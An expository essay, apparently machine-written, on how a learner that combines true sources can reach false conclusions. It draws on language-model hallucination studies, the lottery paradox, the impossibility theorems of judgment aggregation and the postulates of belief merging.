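# When combining true statements produces false conclusions in language model generalization

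## How true statements can lead a learner to a false one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and can then answer questions that the text doesn't answer. Some of these answers are false even though the text they came from was true. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, taught a small model from Meta's Llama family that a person X lives in Indianapolis. When they tested it on which country X lives in, it answered India. The sentence about Indianapolis may be true, and it doesn't mention India.

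This case raises the question of whether any learner that combines many sources must sometimes assert falsehoods that none of them contained, though a small model's poor grasp of geography could also explain this particular error. A source here is a document, author or dataset whose statements the learner takes in. A learner is any procedure that turns the statements of many sources into answers, including answers to questions no source addressed. Both a panel of judges that votes and a neural network are learners in this sense.

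A learner that only makes valid deductions from true statements will reach only true conclusions. An argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, so if the premises are in fact true, the conclusion is too. That conclusion can then serve as a premise for the next step, and this holds for any number of steps or sources. From "X lives in Indianapolis" and "Indianapolis is in the United States", a learner can deduce that X lives in the United States, but not that X lives in India. True statements also cannot contradict one another. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) calls a set of statements consistent if all its members can be true at once, and statements that are all true meet that condition. So anyone who argues that true sources can lead a learner to a false conclusion has to show where the learner used something other than valid deduction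 from true premises.

### How a language model takes in statements

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might follow. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the word that did follow more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. No step checks whether the text is true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the most basic reason for "hallucination", the field's name for a model's nonsensical or false output, is that training aims at a plausible continuation, which need not be true.

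Fine-tuning comes afterwards and adjusts the same weights using a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and researchers often use it to teach a model new facts, as in the Indianapolis case. A prompt is the text that someone gives the trained model to answer or continue.

A trained model cannot look things up in its training text. A fact is "stored in the weights" when the weights make the right word probable whenever a prompt calls for it, even in wordings the model never met. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how this storage develops. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, trained a network on biographies generated from stock sentences, and tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. The network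 first learned only how common each answer was across the whole population. Its progress then stalled, for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to link names to the right attributes.

At the same point in training, the model began to give confident wrong answers about people who appeared in none of the biographies. It was less confident about them than about the people it had studied, but more confident than it should have been with no information about them. The biographies were correct about the invented people they described, so bad data cannot explain these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) claims more generally that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

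### Four openings for error

A true statement can become false when a learner loses its context. A newspaper from 1930 could correctly print "The president is Herbert Hoover." A learner that remembers this sentence without its date may repeat it today, when it is false.

The newspaper's sentence was true on the date printed at the top of the page, but the sentence itself didn't include that date. A sentence can also depend on an unstated place ("July is a winter month" is true in Melbourne but false in Oslo) or on which of two people with the same name it refers to. Lost context is hard to recover. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, with a filter meant to exclude anything later. Later text can still get in when a file's recorded date is wrong or an old book contains a modern introduction. The filter missed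 some of this material, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model trained on the open web learns from sentences of every date mixed together, usually with no such filter.

A learner can reach a false conclusion from true statements by association or induction. For example, if every Parisian it has read about speaks French and Marta lives in Paris, it may conclude that Marta speaks French even if she doesn't.

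Both premises can be true even if Marta moved from Lisbon last week and speaks no French. Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and association links things that tend to occur together. Neither guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, but a learner can hardly do without them, because deduction alone leaves most questions open. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism in language models produces both good and bad inferences, so a model taught where a man called Raul lives may also infer which programming language he uses.

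Peng and colleagues compared a model's scores for possible cities with its scores for possible countries and found that a linear formula, in effect a table of weights from each city to each country, predicted the country scores from the city scores. Many of the weights matched real geography, but Indianapolis had a weight of −0.05 to the United States and 0.15 to India. The researchers attribute a similar error, from "Indonesia" to India, to superficial resemblance, and the shared first letters suggest the same explanation for the Indianapolis error. Across their tests, teaching the model a city led it to the right country 53.7% of the time, against less than 1% by chance. Word frequency also affected the answers. The model correctly placed Karnataka in India, even though Karnataka's largest weight was to Rwanda, because "India" is a common word and "Rwanda" a rare one. For Helsinki, frequency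 led the model to the wrong answer, Sweden.

Associations can also spread well beyond the subject of a text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned a passage linking joy with the color vermilion and then began to use "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Across 1,320 texts, the probability the model gave a key word before learning the text predicted how much the word spread. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread to other contexts. The vermilion passage was a fantasy, so this is not an example of true statements leading to a false one, but a true and surprising sentence could presumably have the same effect.

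A learner can reach a false conclusion even when its sources are mostly true. For example, one page correctly gives a nobleman's birth year as 1492, and another wrongly says he became a duke in the same year. A learner that combines the two dates concludes that he became a duke in the year he was born.

Wikipedia correctly recorded that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia put the title's creation 23 years too early. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 short factual statements at random from the English edition. Their software flagged 44 as possibly in conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and human checkers confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample. The true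 rate is probably higher, since the software can miss conflicts. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and few other large sources are likely to be more consistent.

Two statements can conflict without either being false. In a larger set that the same team checked by hand, 54.7% of the inconsistencies were numerical, many of them dates off by one year, and those look like plain mistakes. But another 27.8% included differing definitions, mismatched times and places, and confusion between similar names, and in these cases both statements may have been true in their own context. Either way, deduction doesn't protect a learner from false conclusions once the premises conflict. It can carry a false premise through to a false conclusion, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so a learner that deduced freely from the whole of Wikipedia could prove anything.

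A learner can reach a false conclusion by accepting every statement that is probable enough. For example, a lottery has 100 tickets, and exactly one will win. A learner that accepts every statement at least 99% probable will accept that each individual ticket will lose, and so conclude that no ticket will win.

Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. The learner starts from a single true source, the rules of the lottery, and assigns correct probabilities. Yet it accepts that each of the hundred tickets will lose, and one of those statements must be false. The other routes to error in this section make a false conclusion possible or likely, but not certain.

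A higher threshold helps, and List reports exactly how high it must be for groups that vote. A set of statements is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Let *k* be the size of the largest such set among the statements at issue. If each member of a group holds consistent views, and the group accepts a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, it will never accept an inconsistent set. For any *k* accepted statements, fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each one, so those who reject at least one of them make up less than the whole group. Somebody therefore accepts all *k*, and because that person's views are consistent, the *k* statements are too.

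The same counting works with probabilities instead of shares of the group. In the lottery, *k* is 100, because any 99 tickets can lose together but all 100 cannot. The threshold must therefore be above 99%, which is exactly the probability that a given ticket loses. With a million tickets it would have to be above 99.9999%, and no fixed threshold short of certainty is safe for every lottery. The cautious learner therefore no longer has a view about any particular ticket. It may also accept two statements without accepting a conclusion that follows from them together, because the conclusion can be less probable than either. The threshold guarantees only that the accepted statements are consistent, so an accepted statement can still be false.

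### Three kinds of falsehood

A learner that gives the wrong date for the dukedom is repeating a false statement from one of its sources. The error doesn't come from combining statements, and the obvious remedy is a better source.

The India answer is a falsehood no source stated, meaning a false statement by the learner that appears in none of its sources. The label applies whether the sources contradict the statement or don't address it. The ennobled infant also counts, although one of the two dates behind that answer was wrong. Lost context is a less obvious case, because the words "The president is Herbert Hoover" did appear in a source. But the newspaper's statement was about 1930, and a learner that asserts it of the present is making a different statement. It makes more sense to compare statements with their context filled in, and by that standard no source stated this falsehood.

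A learner does worse when it gives a false answer that contradicts every source. For example, if one history dates a bridge to 1900 and another to 1910, the learner might average the dates and answer 1905. That answer contradicts both histories, and it is false if either one is right.

The theorems on combining sources differ in which of these failures they force. The impossibility theorems about voting show that rules of a certain type must sometimes produce inconsistent verdicts. At least one of those verdicts is false, but most voters may well have given it, so the theorems do not by themselves show that a rule will produce a falsehood no source stated. Learning theory addresses that failure more directly. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of hallucination, divides all possible statements into the observed, which occur in the training text, and the unobserved, which do not. If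 everything in the training text is true, any falsehood the model utters must be unobserved.

### What combining sources can mean

Voting is the simplest method. Each source accepts or rejects each statement on a list, and the learner follows the majority or another rule that combines all the verdicts into one set.

In belief merging, a problem studied in computer science, a learner must combine several belief bases into one consistent whole. Each base is a consistent set of logical formulas that may leave many questions open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with four medical experts and four vaccines for people over 65. Two experts hold that vaccines A and B work. A third holds that D works and A does not. The fourth holds that A works and that, if B works, C does too. Together, these beliefs contradict each other about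 A. One method keeps each of the largest consistent subsets of the combined formulas, which leaves A undecided because the method ignores how many experts support each formula. A merging method that counts the experts can side with the three who accept A over the one who rejects it. Both methods accept that B works and that C works if B does, so they conclude that C works, although no expert said so. If the fourth expert was wrong about the conditional, this conclusion may be false, even though the deduction is valid and no source stated the falsehood.

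When sources give probabilities, the learner can average them. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% and another puts it at 40%, an equally weighted average is 60%. Statisticians call this method linear pooling, and it can give some sources more weight than others.

Language model developers usually fit one network to all the sources at once. The training doesn't specify how to settle disagreements, or even which sentences came from the same source. Every text changes the same weights, and any rule for combining the sources is a by-product of making the next word more probable. The sources can then interfere with each other even where they agree, whereas a panel of judges that votes on each case separately can hear new cases without changing its old verdicts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their network on biographies of new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed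 within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people, even though none of the new biographies contradicted an old one. Mixing some of the old biographies back in repaired part of the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

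## Judges voting on connected questions: the impossibility theorems of judgment aggregation

Majority voting works as a way to combine sources on one question at a time, since the group is wrong only when most of its members are. But when questions depend on each other, the majority's answers can contradict one another even if each voter's answers are consistent.

### The contract case

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes this example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager.

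| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings. Yet two of the three judges find a contract, two find a breach, and two deny liability. Only judge 3 finds both a contract and a breach, so only judge 3 finds liability.

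Legal scholars named this the doctrinal paradox and treated it as a choice between procedures. The defendant is found not liable if the judges vote on liability alone, but liable if they vote on the two premises and then apply the law. According to Mongin's (2018) survey chapter *Judgment Aggregation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit generalized the problem by asking how everything the court accepts, including the legal rule, could be inconsistent as a set when each judge's own set is consistent. The contradiction can also develop over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. If they consider each vote separately, they may end up with an inconsistent program.

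### The List–Pettit theorem

A judgment set is the list of yes-or-no verdicts that one source gives on connected statements, and an aggregation rule is a function that turns several judgment sets into one collective set. Majority voting fails on the contract table, but perhaps a two-thirds rule or something cleverer would do better. List and Pettit proved that a whole class of rules fails with it. Suppose the list contains two logically unrelated statements *a* and *b*, the conjunction "*a* and *b*", and the negations of all three. For a group of two or more, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

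- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgment sets that the members could hold, provided each member's set is complete and consistent. A complete set contains, for every statement on the list, either the statement or its negation.
- Anonymity: if the members swap judgment sets among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the collective verdict on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement. If exactly the same people accept *a* as accept "not *b*", the group must accept both or neither.
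- Rational output: the collective set is complete and consistent.

List and Pettit also require the collective set to contain everything that follows from it. They need this condition because their definition of consistency only rules out accepting both a statement and its negation. If consistency had its ordinary meaning, that all the statements could be true at once, any complete and consistent set would already meet the condition.

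The proof is short. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many members accept it. Two statements with the same number of supporters must therefore both be in the collective set or both be out of it.

Suppose three judges vote as in the contract case, where *a* stands for the contract and *b* for the breach. Judges 1 and 3 accept *a*. Judges 2 and 3 accept *b*. Judges 1 and 2 accept "not (*a* and *b*)". Each of these statements has two supporters, so the group accepts all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not *a*", "not *b*" and "*a* and *b*", which also contradict each other.

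The example extends to any larger odd group by adding judges in pairs. One member of each pair accepts *a*, *b* and "*a* and *b*", and the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter for each of *a*, *b* and "not (*a* and *b*)", so the three counts stay equal and the same argument applies. In an even group, if half the members accept *a* and half reject it, *a* and "not *a*" have equal support. The group therefore accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

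The argument applies equally to majority rule, a two-thirds rule, a rule that requires unanimity for every verdict, and even a rule that always sides with the minority. The failure doesn't depend on ties, since it also occurs in odd-sized groups, which have none.

### Dropping equal treatment

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It requires a court to settle a conjunction by the same method as its parts, and there is no obvious reason why a court should. A weaker condition, independence, still requires the collective verdict on a statement to depend only on the members' verdicts on that statement, but it lets the method vary from one statement to the next.

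Even independence needs a defense, because the judges' opinions about the contract seem relevant to the question of liability. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), a study of questions with more than two possible answers, raises this objection and replies that independence makes manipulation harder. Mongin's chapter gives a simple version of this reply. Under independence, whoever draws up the list of questions cannot change the verdict on one by adding or removing others.

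Replacing systematicity with independence removes the impossibility for the contract list. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, describe a rule under which the court accepts *a*, *b* or "*a* and *b*" only if every judge does, and otherwise accepts the negation. All the judges accept "*a* and *b*" exactly when they all accept *a* and all accept *b*, so the result is always consistent. On the contract table the court would find no contract, no breach and no liability. This doesn't refute the List–Pettit theorem, because the rule is not systematic. "There was a contract" needs three votes, while "there was no contract" needs only one. This asymmetry is also the rule's flaw, since it lets a single skeptical judge settle any of the questions.

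For other lists, the impossibility is unavoidable. The exact result uses conditional entailment. A verdict *p* conditionally entails a verdict *q* if *p* and some other verdicts from the list together force *q*, and those other verdicts are compatible both with *p* and with the denial of *q*. A list is totally blocked if chains of conditional entailment lead from every verdict to every other, even from a statement to its own negation.

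Nehring and Puppe proved that dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed member, is the only rule that meets three conditions exactly when the list is totally blocked. The conditions are independence, respect for unanimity, and monotonicity (a statement never loses because it gained a supporter). Dokow and Holzman showed that monotonicity can be dropped if the list also contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate two of its members. Very few lists fail this second requirement, only those that we could write with "not" and "if and only if" alone. For example, on the list *a*, *b*, "*a* if and only if *b*", a group of three can accept whatever an odd number of members accept. The result is always consistent, but the rule is absurd because a statement accepted with one supporter is rejected when it gains a second.

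The impossibility result doesn't apply to the contract list because no chain of inferences on it leads from a denial to an acceptance. A judge who denies *a* must deny "*a* and *b*", and one who denies "*a* and *b*" but accepts *a* must deny *b*. If we add "*a* or *b*", a judge who accepts it and denies *a* has to accept *b*. This links a denial to an acceptance, so the list becomes totally blocked and only dictatorships satisfy the theorem's conditions. Mongin's chapter shows that the same happens if the judges also vote on the legal rule. A judge who denies liability, and also denies that the defendant is liable exactly when there was a contract and a breach, must accept that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it.

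The proof reuses the contract case with coalitions in place of judges. A coalition is decisive for a verdict if the group adopts that verdict whenever exactly the coalition's members hold it. Suppose *p* conditionally entails *q*, so that *p* and "not *q*" belong to some minimally inconsistent set. Suppose also that a coalition decisive for *p* accepts *p* and *q*, everyone else accepts "not *p*" and "not *q*", and everyone accepts the rest of the set. Each person rejects exactly one member of the inconsistent set, so each person is consistent. If the coalition were not also decisive for *q*, the group would accept the entire inconsistent set.

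On a totally blocked list, the same coalitions are therefore decisive for every verdict. We can now split a decisive coalition in two and consider a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members. One part of the coalition rejects the first member of the set, the other part rejects the second, and everyone outside the coalition rejects the third. Each person accepts all the other members. If neither part were decisive alone, the group would again accept the whole inconsistent set, so one of the parts must be decisive. The whole group is decisive because the rule respects unanimity, and repeated splitting reduces the decisive coalition to one person. The condition on negating two members ensures that others cannot undo this person's verdict by agreeing with it.

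The result carries over easily to other settings. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) uses a similar strategy for statements about what is possible or necessary. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026), the "voters" are perspectives on how to apply vague terms, and under the same conditions one perspective alone has to determine the outcome.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, require only that a rule treat each statement and its negation alike. The rule may use majority voting for one statement and a single expert's opinion for another. On the plain contract list (*a*, *b*, "*a* and *b*"), and on most of the standard examples, every such rule that respects unanimity is still a dictatorship. A group without a dictator therefore needs a rule that favors yes or no on at least some questions,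 as the unanimity rule favors no.

### Contradictions and falsehoods

When combined judgments are inconsistent, at least one must be false, but a source may have already stated that falsehood. In the contract case, the court accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable. Two judges accepted each of these statements, including whichever is false. More generally, if a rule accepts only statements that at least one source accepted, any falsehood in its result came from a source.

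The theorems also require sources that disagree, and complete judgment sets can disagree only if at least one contains a false judgment. Judges who answered every question correctly would all hold the same set, and any rule that respects unanimity would return it. Under universal domain, the inputs can include false judgments. Because the theorems require complete judgment sets, they don't cover sources that give only true answers but leave some questions unanswered.

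### Three judges who all deny damages

Another example, from *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005), comes closer to producing a new falsehood. Three judges hear a claim for damages. The law awards damages if and only if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused harm as a result.

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge I | yes | yes | no | no |
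| Judge II | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge III | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority on premises, then the law | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Damages require all three premises, and each judge rejects a different one, so all three judges deny damages. But each premise has two votes, so a panel that votes on the premises and then applies the law awards damages that every member opposes. List and Pettit describe the same pattern in a workplace. Majorities of the employees think that a danger is serious, that a safety device would work, and that they can bear the pay cut to buy it, but no employee believes all three.

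Suppose the defendant did have a duty and was negligent, but the negligence caused no harm. Then judge I is right about everything, and the panel is wrong to award damages. The error starts with an ordinary mistake by judges II and III, who accepted causation. By majority vote, the panel combined their mistake with two true findings and deduced that damages were due, which all three judges denied. If all three premises are true, however, the panel is right and all three judges are wrong about damages.

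Under a premise-based rule, the panel pools its verdicts on the premises and then deduces the conclusion. Nehring asks when such a rule always respects a unanimous conclusion, a requirement called the Pareto principle. He lets the panel vote on each premise separately, using different methods for different premises if it wishes. He assumes that extra support never causes a premise to be rejected, that a unanimous vote on a premise prevails, and that accepting one more premise never turns a positive decision into a negative one. Unlike Dokow and Holzman, he doesn't require independence for the conclusion, so his result can't be attributed to an unreasonable demand that the panel vote on the conclusion separately.

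For a conjunction of *K* premises, requiring more than 1 − 1/*K* of the panel to support each premise solves the problem. If the panel then accepts all *K* premises, at least one member also accepts them all and so favors damages, by the same counting that made List's voting threshold safe. Three premises require more than two-thirds, which on a panel of three means everyone. A simple majority is enough for two premises, so the contract court can never overturn a unanimous verdict on liability by voting on contract and breach.

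A conjunction is an unusually easy case, though. Suppose a job candidate needs at least two of four strengths: research, teaching, service and outreach. One referee credits a candidate with research and teaching, a second with research and service, and a third with research and outreach. Only research gets a majority, so a committee that votes on each strength rejects a candidate whom every referee would hire. If the committee instead credits a strength whenever at least one referee does, it can hire a candidate whom every referee would reject. This happens when one referee credits the candidate only with teaching, another only with service, and the third with nothing.

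No choice of quotas avoids both errors in the job example. In general, suppose a positive decision requires at least *L* of *K* premises, and the group accepts a premise when its support exceeds that premise's quota. To guarantee that whenever the group accepts *L* premises, some member accepts all of them, the quotas must average at least 1 − 1/*L*. A negative decision requires the group to reject at least *K* − *L* + 1 premises. To guarantee that some member also rejects all of these, the quotas must average at most 1/(*K* − *L* + 1). Both conditions can be met only when *L* is 1, when *L* equals *K*, or when the decision needs two premises out of three. In the job example, the quotas would have to average at least one-half and at most one-third. Nehring proves that unequal voting power doesn't help, because with four or more premises and *L* strictly between 1 and *K*, only a dictatorship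 avoids both errors.

His general theorem covers indecomposable decisions, meaning those for which no single premise is necessary and none is sufficient. If such a decision depends on five or more premises, every premise-by-premise rule without a dictator will overturn a unanimous conclusion for some combination of opinions. With fewer premises there are a few exceptions, such as "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)". Majority voting works in that case because any two majorities overlap, so if the group accepts *a* and *b*, some member accepts both.

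When a premise is necessary or sufficient for the decision, the panel can set it aside and repeat the test on the rest. If the panel can remove every premise this way, suitable quotas exist, but they can be extreme. Nehring describes a decision with six nested premises where at least one quota must be at least as lopsided as nine-tenths to one-tenth, whereas a plain conjunction of six premises needs only five-sixths. If the panel is left with an indecomposable core, in which no premise is necessary or sufficient, someone has a veto or dictatorial power over at least one premise.

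Letting the best-informed source decide each question doesn't help either. Suppose one expert decides *a* and another decides *b*. The first accepts *a* and rejects *b*, and the second does the reverse. Both reject "*a* and *b*", but the group accepts it because it defers to each expert on that expert's own question. Nehring credits this example to Dietrich and List, and he proves that the conflict can arise whenever two premises go to groups of experts with no member in common. If both experts are right about their own questions, the group's conclusion is true even though both of them reject it.

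### What the ways round cost

The theorems allow several ways to get a consistent answer, but each has a drawback. The crudest is to let one source decide everything. Every conclusion the group reaches then comes from that source, but the group learns nothing from the others.

A premise-based rule gives up independence for the conclusion. In the contract case it makes the defendant liable against a majority of the court, and on the damages panel it overrides every member. Somebody also has to decide which statements count as premises. List and Pettit point out that people differ on this, because one person may find it natural to reason from the parts to the compound statement, while another may be surer of the compound. The order of the votes can also change the findings when the judges' opinions stay the same. If the contract court votes first on the contract and then on liability, it finds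 a contract and no liability, so it must conclude that there was no breach, although a majority believes there was one.

Mongin's chapter reports a theorem by Dietrich and Mongin on requiring the premise-based rule to respect unanimity on every statement as well. If the judges also vote on the legal rule as a premise, independence on the premises and unanimity on all statements together make one judge a dictator over the premises. If they take the legal rule as given, majority voting on contract and breach meets both conditions without a dictator. The difference matters for any group that debates both the facts and what follows from them.

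Under a conclusion-based rule, the judges vote only on liability. The verdict matches the majority's view of the outcome, but the court has no findings to support it. If the court published the majority's findings on contract and breach, they would imply the opposite verdict.

Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, generalizes the premise-based approach by letting the collective verdict on a statement depend on the members' verdicts on every statement relevant to it. The contract and the breach, for instance, are relevant to liability but not to each other. The group settles the most basic statements first and votes on a later statement only if the earlier verdicts leave it open. Dietrich proves that the group's verdicts are always consistent if a premise of a premise counts as a premise, and if the premises behind mutually irrelevant statements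 place no further logical constraints on each other.

This replaces one strict condition with the need to specify which statements are relevant to which others, and it does not remove the impossibilities. Dietrich proves four more, even with a weaker version of unanimity that requires the group to accept a unanimously accepted statement only if that statement has a single possible explanation. "Not (*a* and *b*)" has three possible explanations: only *a* is false, only *b* is false, or both are. People who agree on it may therefore disagree about why. The judges' shared denial on the damages panel is an agreement of this kind, so Dietrich's condition doesn't require the panel to preserve it.

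Majority voting gives consistent results in some groups because the members' opinions happen to follow a certain pattern. List and Pettit describe a group with an odd number of members who can be arranged from left to right so that, for every statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The middle member is then in the majority on every statement, so majority voting returns that person's judgment set, which is consistent. But nothing guarantees that opinions will follow this pattern. Discussion might bring them closer to it, though List and Pettit cite work that casts doubt even on that.

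A group can also abstain. If it accepts only what all its members accept, it never contradicts itself and never overrides a unanimous view, but it may settle very few questions. The contract court would make no finding on contract, breach or liability. The damages panel would deny damages without giving a reason. In a large group, a supermajority threshold like List's allows more answers than unanimity, but many questions can remain open. List and Pettit compare a group that acts only on such broad agreement to one in suspended animation.

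The last possibility is to drop independence altogether and choose a consistent judgment set by looking at all the votes at once. Distance-based merging, a method from computer science, does this, as does the maxmin rule that Nehring discusses, which picks the consistent set whose least popular verdict has the most support. The maxmin rule always respects unanimity, but it has odd side effects. In one of Nehring's examples, seven judges decide on duty and negligence, both of which are required for damages. Four judges find negligence, and so does the panel. Then two of the other judges switch to finding that the defendant had a duty. The panel now finds a duty but no longer finds negligence, although no judge's vote on negligence has changed. Nehring regards such a finding as a rationalization after the fact, because the panel sticks to its denial of damages and gives up whichever premise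 has the weakest support.

### When everyone may be wrong

Nehring and Mongin both argue that it is sometimes right to override a unanimous view, although the discussion so far has treated this as a failure.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to relying on unanimous agreement when people agree for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbor. One group wants it because they expect a large influx of goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The other group values that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic, which would leave it intact. Mongin concludes that their unanimity gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge. It also gives no reason to refuse, so the example doesn't show that the unanimous choice is wrong.

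Nehring's answer depends on whose interests are at stake. If two people are deciding whether to invest their own money and both expect a loss, their shared refusal should stand, even if a calculation from their pooled premises favors the investment. They can disagree about the premises without being irrational, and they have a right to make their own mistakes. Two trustees investing for a child have no such right, and their opinions matter only as information about what is best for the child. A learner that answers questions for other people seems closer to the trustees.

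On this view, the judges' shared conclusion about damages adds nothing to their votes on the premises, because each judge deduced it from those premises. Nehring limits this argument mainly to premises that rest on separate evidence. The argument would be weaker if a judge had some direct evidence about the conclusion.

That doesn't make the award correct. Suppose each premise is equally likely to be true or false before the vote, and each judge gets each premise right with probability *p*, independently of everything else. When two judges accept a premise and one rejects it, the rejection cancels one acceptance, and the premise is true with probability *p*. All three premises are then true with probability *p*³. If judges are right 70% of the time, that is about 34%, so the panel should deny damages. If they are right 90% of the time, it is about 73%, so the panel should award damages even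 though every judge would deny them. The break-even point is about 79%. A panel that always follows the majority on each premise ignores how reliable the judges are, and so does one that always follows a unanimous conclusion.

Mongin also has an example where the unanimous view is certainly wrong. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, and neither sees the other's. An observer who sees neither ball asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (including zero) or odd, and both answer "odd". Each would answer this way only after drawing a white ball, since the other person probably drew a black one. Both must therefore have drawn white balls, which makes the total two, an even number.

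Suppose one ball in twenty is white. Someone who has drawn a black ball thinks the other person probably did too, and answers "even". Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other ball has only a 5% chance of being white, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can therefore conclude that both balls were white, so the number of white balls is two, which is even. Each person reasoned correctly from what they had seen. If they hear each other's answers, both will change their minds.

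## Combining doctors' prescriptions: the postulates of belief merging

Several doctors examine the same patient, and each writes a prescription. As Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) point out in *Disjunctive Merging*, mixing the prescriptions could harm the patient. Suppose there are three drugs. The first doctor prescribes A and B, the second A and C, and the third B and C. Two of the three doctors prescribe each drug, so voting on each drug separately would give the patient all three, a treatment that every doctor decided against.

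The opinions follow the same pattern as on Nehring's damages panel, but belief merging can consider the statements together instead of settling them one at a time, by selecting the states of the world that best fit everything the sources hold. It also covers the case the voting theorems leave out, where every source is true but incomplete.

### The nine postulates

In this theory, a world assigns true or false to every basic fact. Here the basic facts are whether the patient should take A, B and C, so 110 is the world in which the patient should take A and B but not C. A source's belief base allows the worlds where all its formulas are true. The first doctor's base allows only 110. The base of a doctor who insists on A and has no opinion about the other drugs allows 100, 101, 110 and 111.

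A merging operator takes a collection of bases *E* and a constraint *μ*, which is a formula that the answer must respect, such as a law of physics or a hospital rule. It returns one merged base, Δμ(*E*). Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, survey nine basic postulates for such operators, where "IC" stands for "integrity constraints":

- IC0: The merged base respects the constraint.
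- IC1: If *μ* is consistent, then Δμ(*E*) is consistent. This holds even when the sources contradict each other.
- IC2: If ⋀*E* ∧ *μ* is consistent, then Δμ(*E*) ≡ ⋀*E* ∧ *μ*. Here ⋀*E* is the conjunction of all the bases, and ≡ means logical equivalence. If the sources and the constraint can all be true together, merging just joins them with "and".
- IC3: Only content matters. Rewording a base or the constraint, without changing which worlds it allows, doesn't change the result.
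- IC4: If two sources both respect the constraint, the result of merging them cannot be compatible with one and contradict the other.
- IC5: If the results for two groups of sources both allow a world, the result for the combined group allows it too.
- IC6: If the results for two groups have any worlds in common, the result for the combined group allows only those.
- IC7: If the constraint becomes stricter but still permits a world that the operator had chosen, the operator still chooses it.
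- IC8: If the stricter constraint permits at least one of the worlds chosen before, the operator adds no new ones.

An operator satisfies all nine postulates exactly when it uses a suitable kind of ranking. For each group of sources, it ranks every world by plausibility, and the merged base allows the highest-ranked worlds that the constraint permits. The rankings for different groups must also be compatible. For instance, if two groups both rank one world above another, the combined group must too. But the postulates put few limits on what makes a world plausible when the sources disagree.

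### Sources that are all true

If the constraint and every source are true, they can't contradict one another. An operator that satisfies IC2 then returns their conjunction, and everything that follows from it is true, however many sources there are and however little each one covers. This applies only to statements that are true with their context filled in, which excludes the undated sentence about President Hoover.

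This safety requires only half of IC2, namely that the merged base allow every world that the constraint and all the sources allow. Everaere and colleagues treat this condition as one form of unanimity. An operator that ignored the sources and returned only the constraint would meet it, but would be useless. The other half of IC2 requires that the merged base allow no further worlds, which lets a learner conclude more than any of its sources did.

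Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, illustrate this with the bases {*a*, *b* implies *c*} and {*a*, *b*}. Let *a* mean that a patient has a fever, *b* that the patient has a rash, and *c* that the patient has measles. One doctor records the fever and writes that if the patient has a rash, the patient has measles. The other records the fever and the rash. Measles follows from the two sets of notes together but from neither alone.

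Another of their examples shows that a vote can miss a conclusion that follows from the voters' combined knowledge. Suppose two nurses know that a patient received drug P or drug Q, and a third knows only that nobody on the ward gets Q without P. Merging gives P, because the patient received P even if they also received Q. If the nurses vote on whether the patient received P, all three abstain because none of them knows enough alone to answer.

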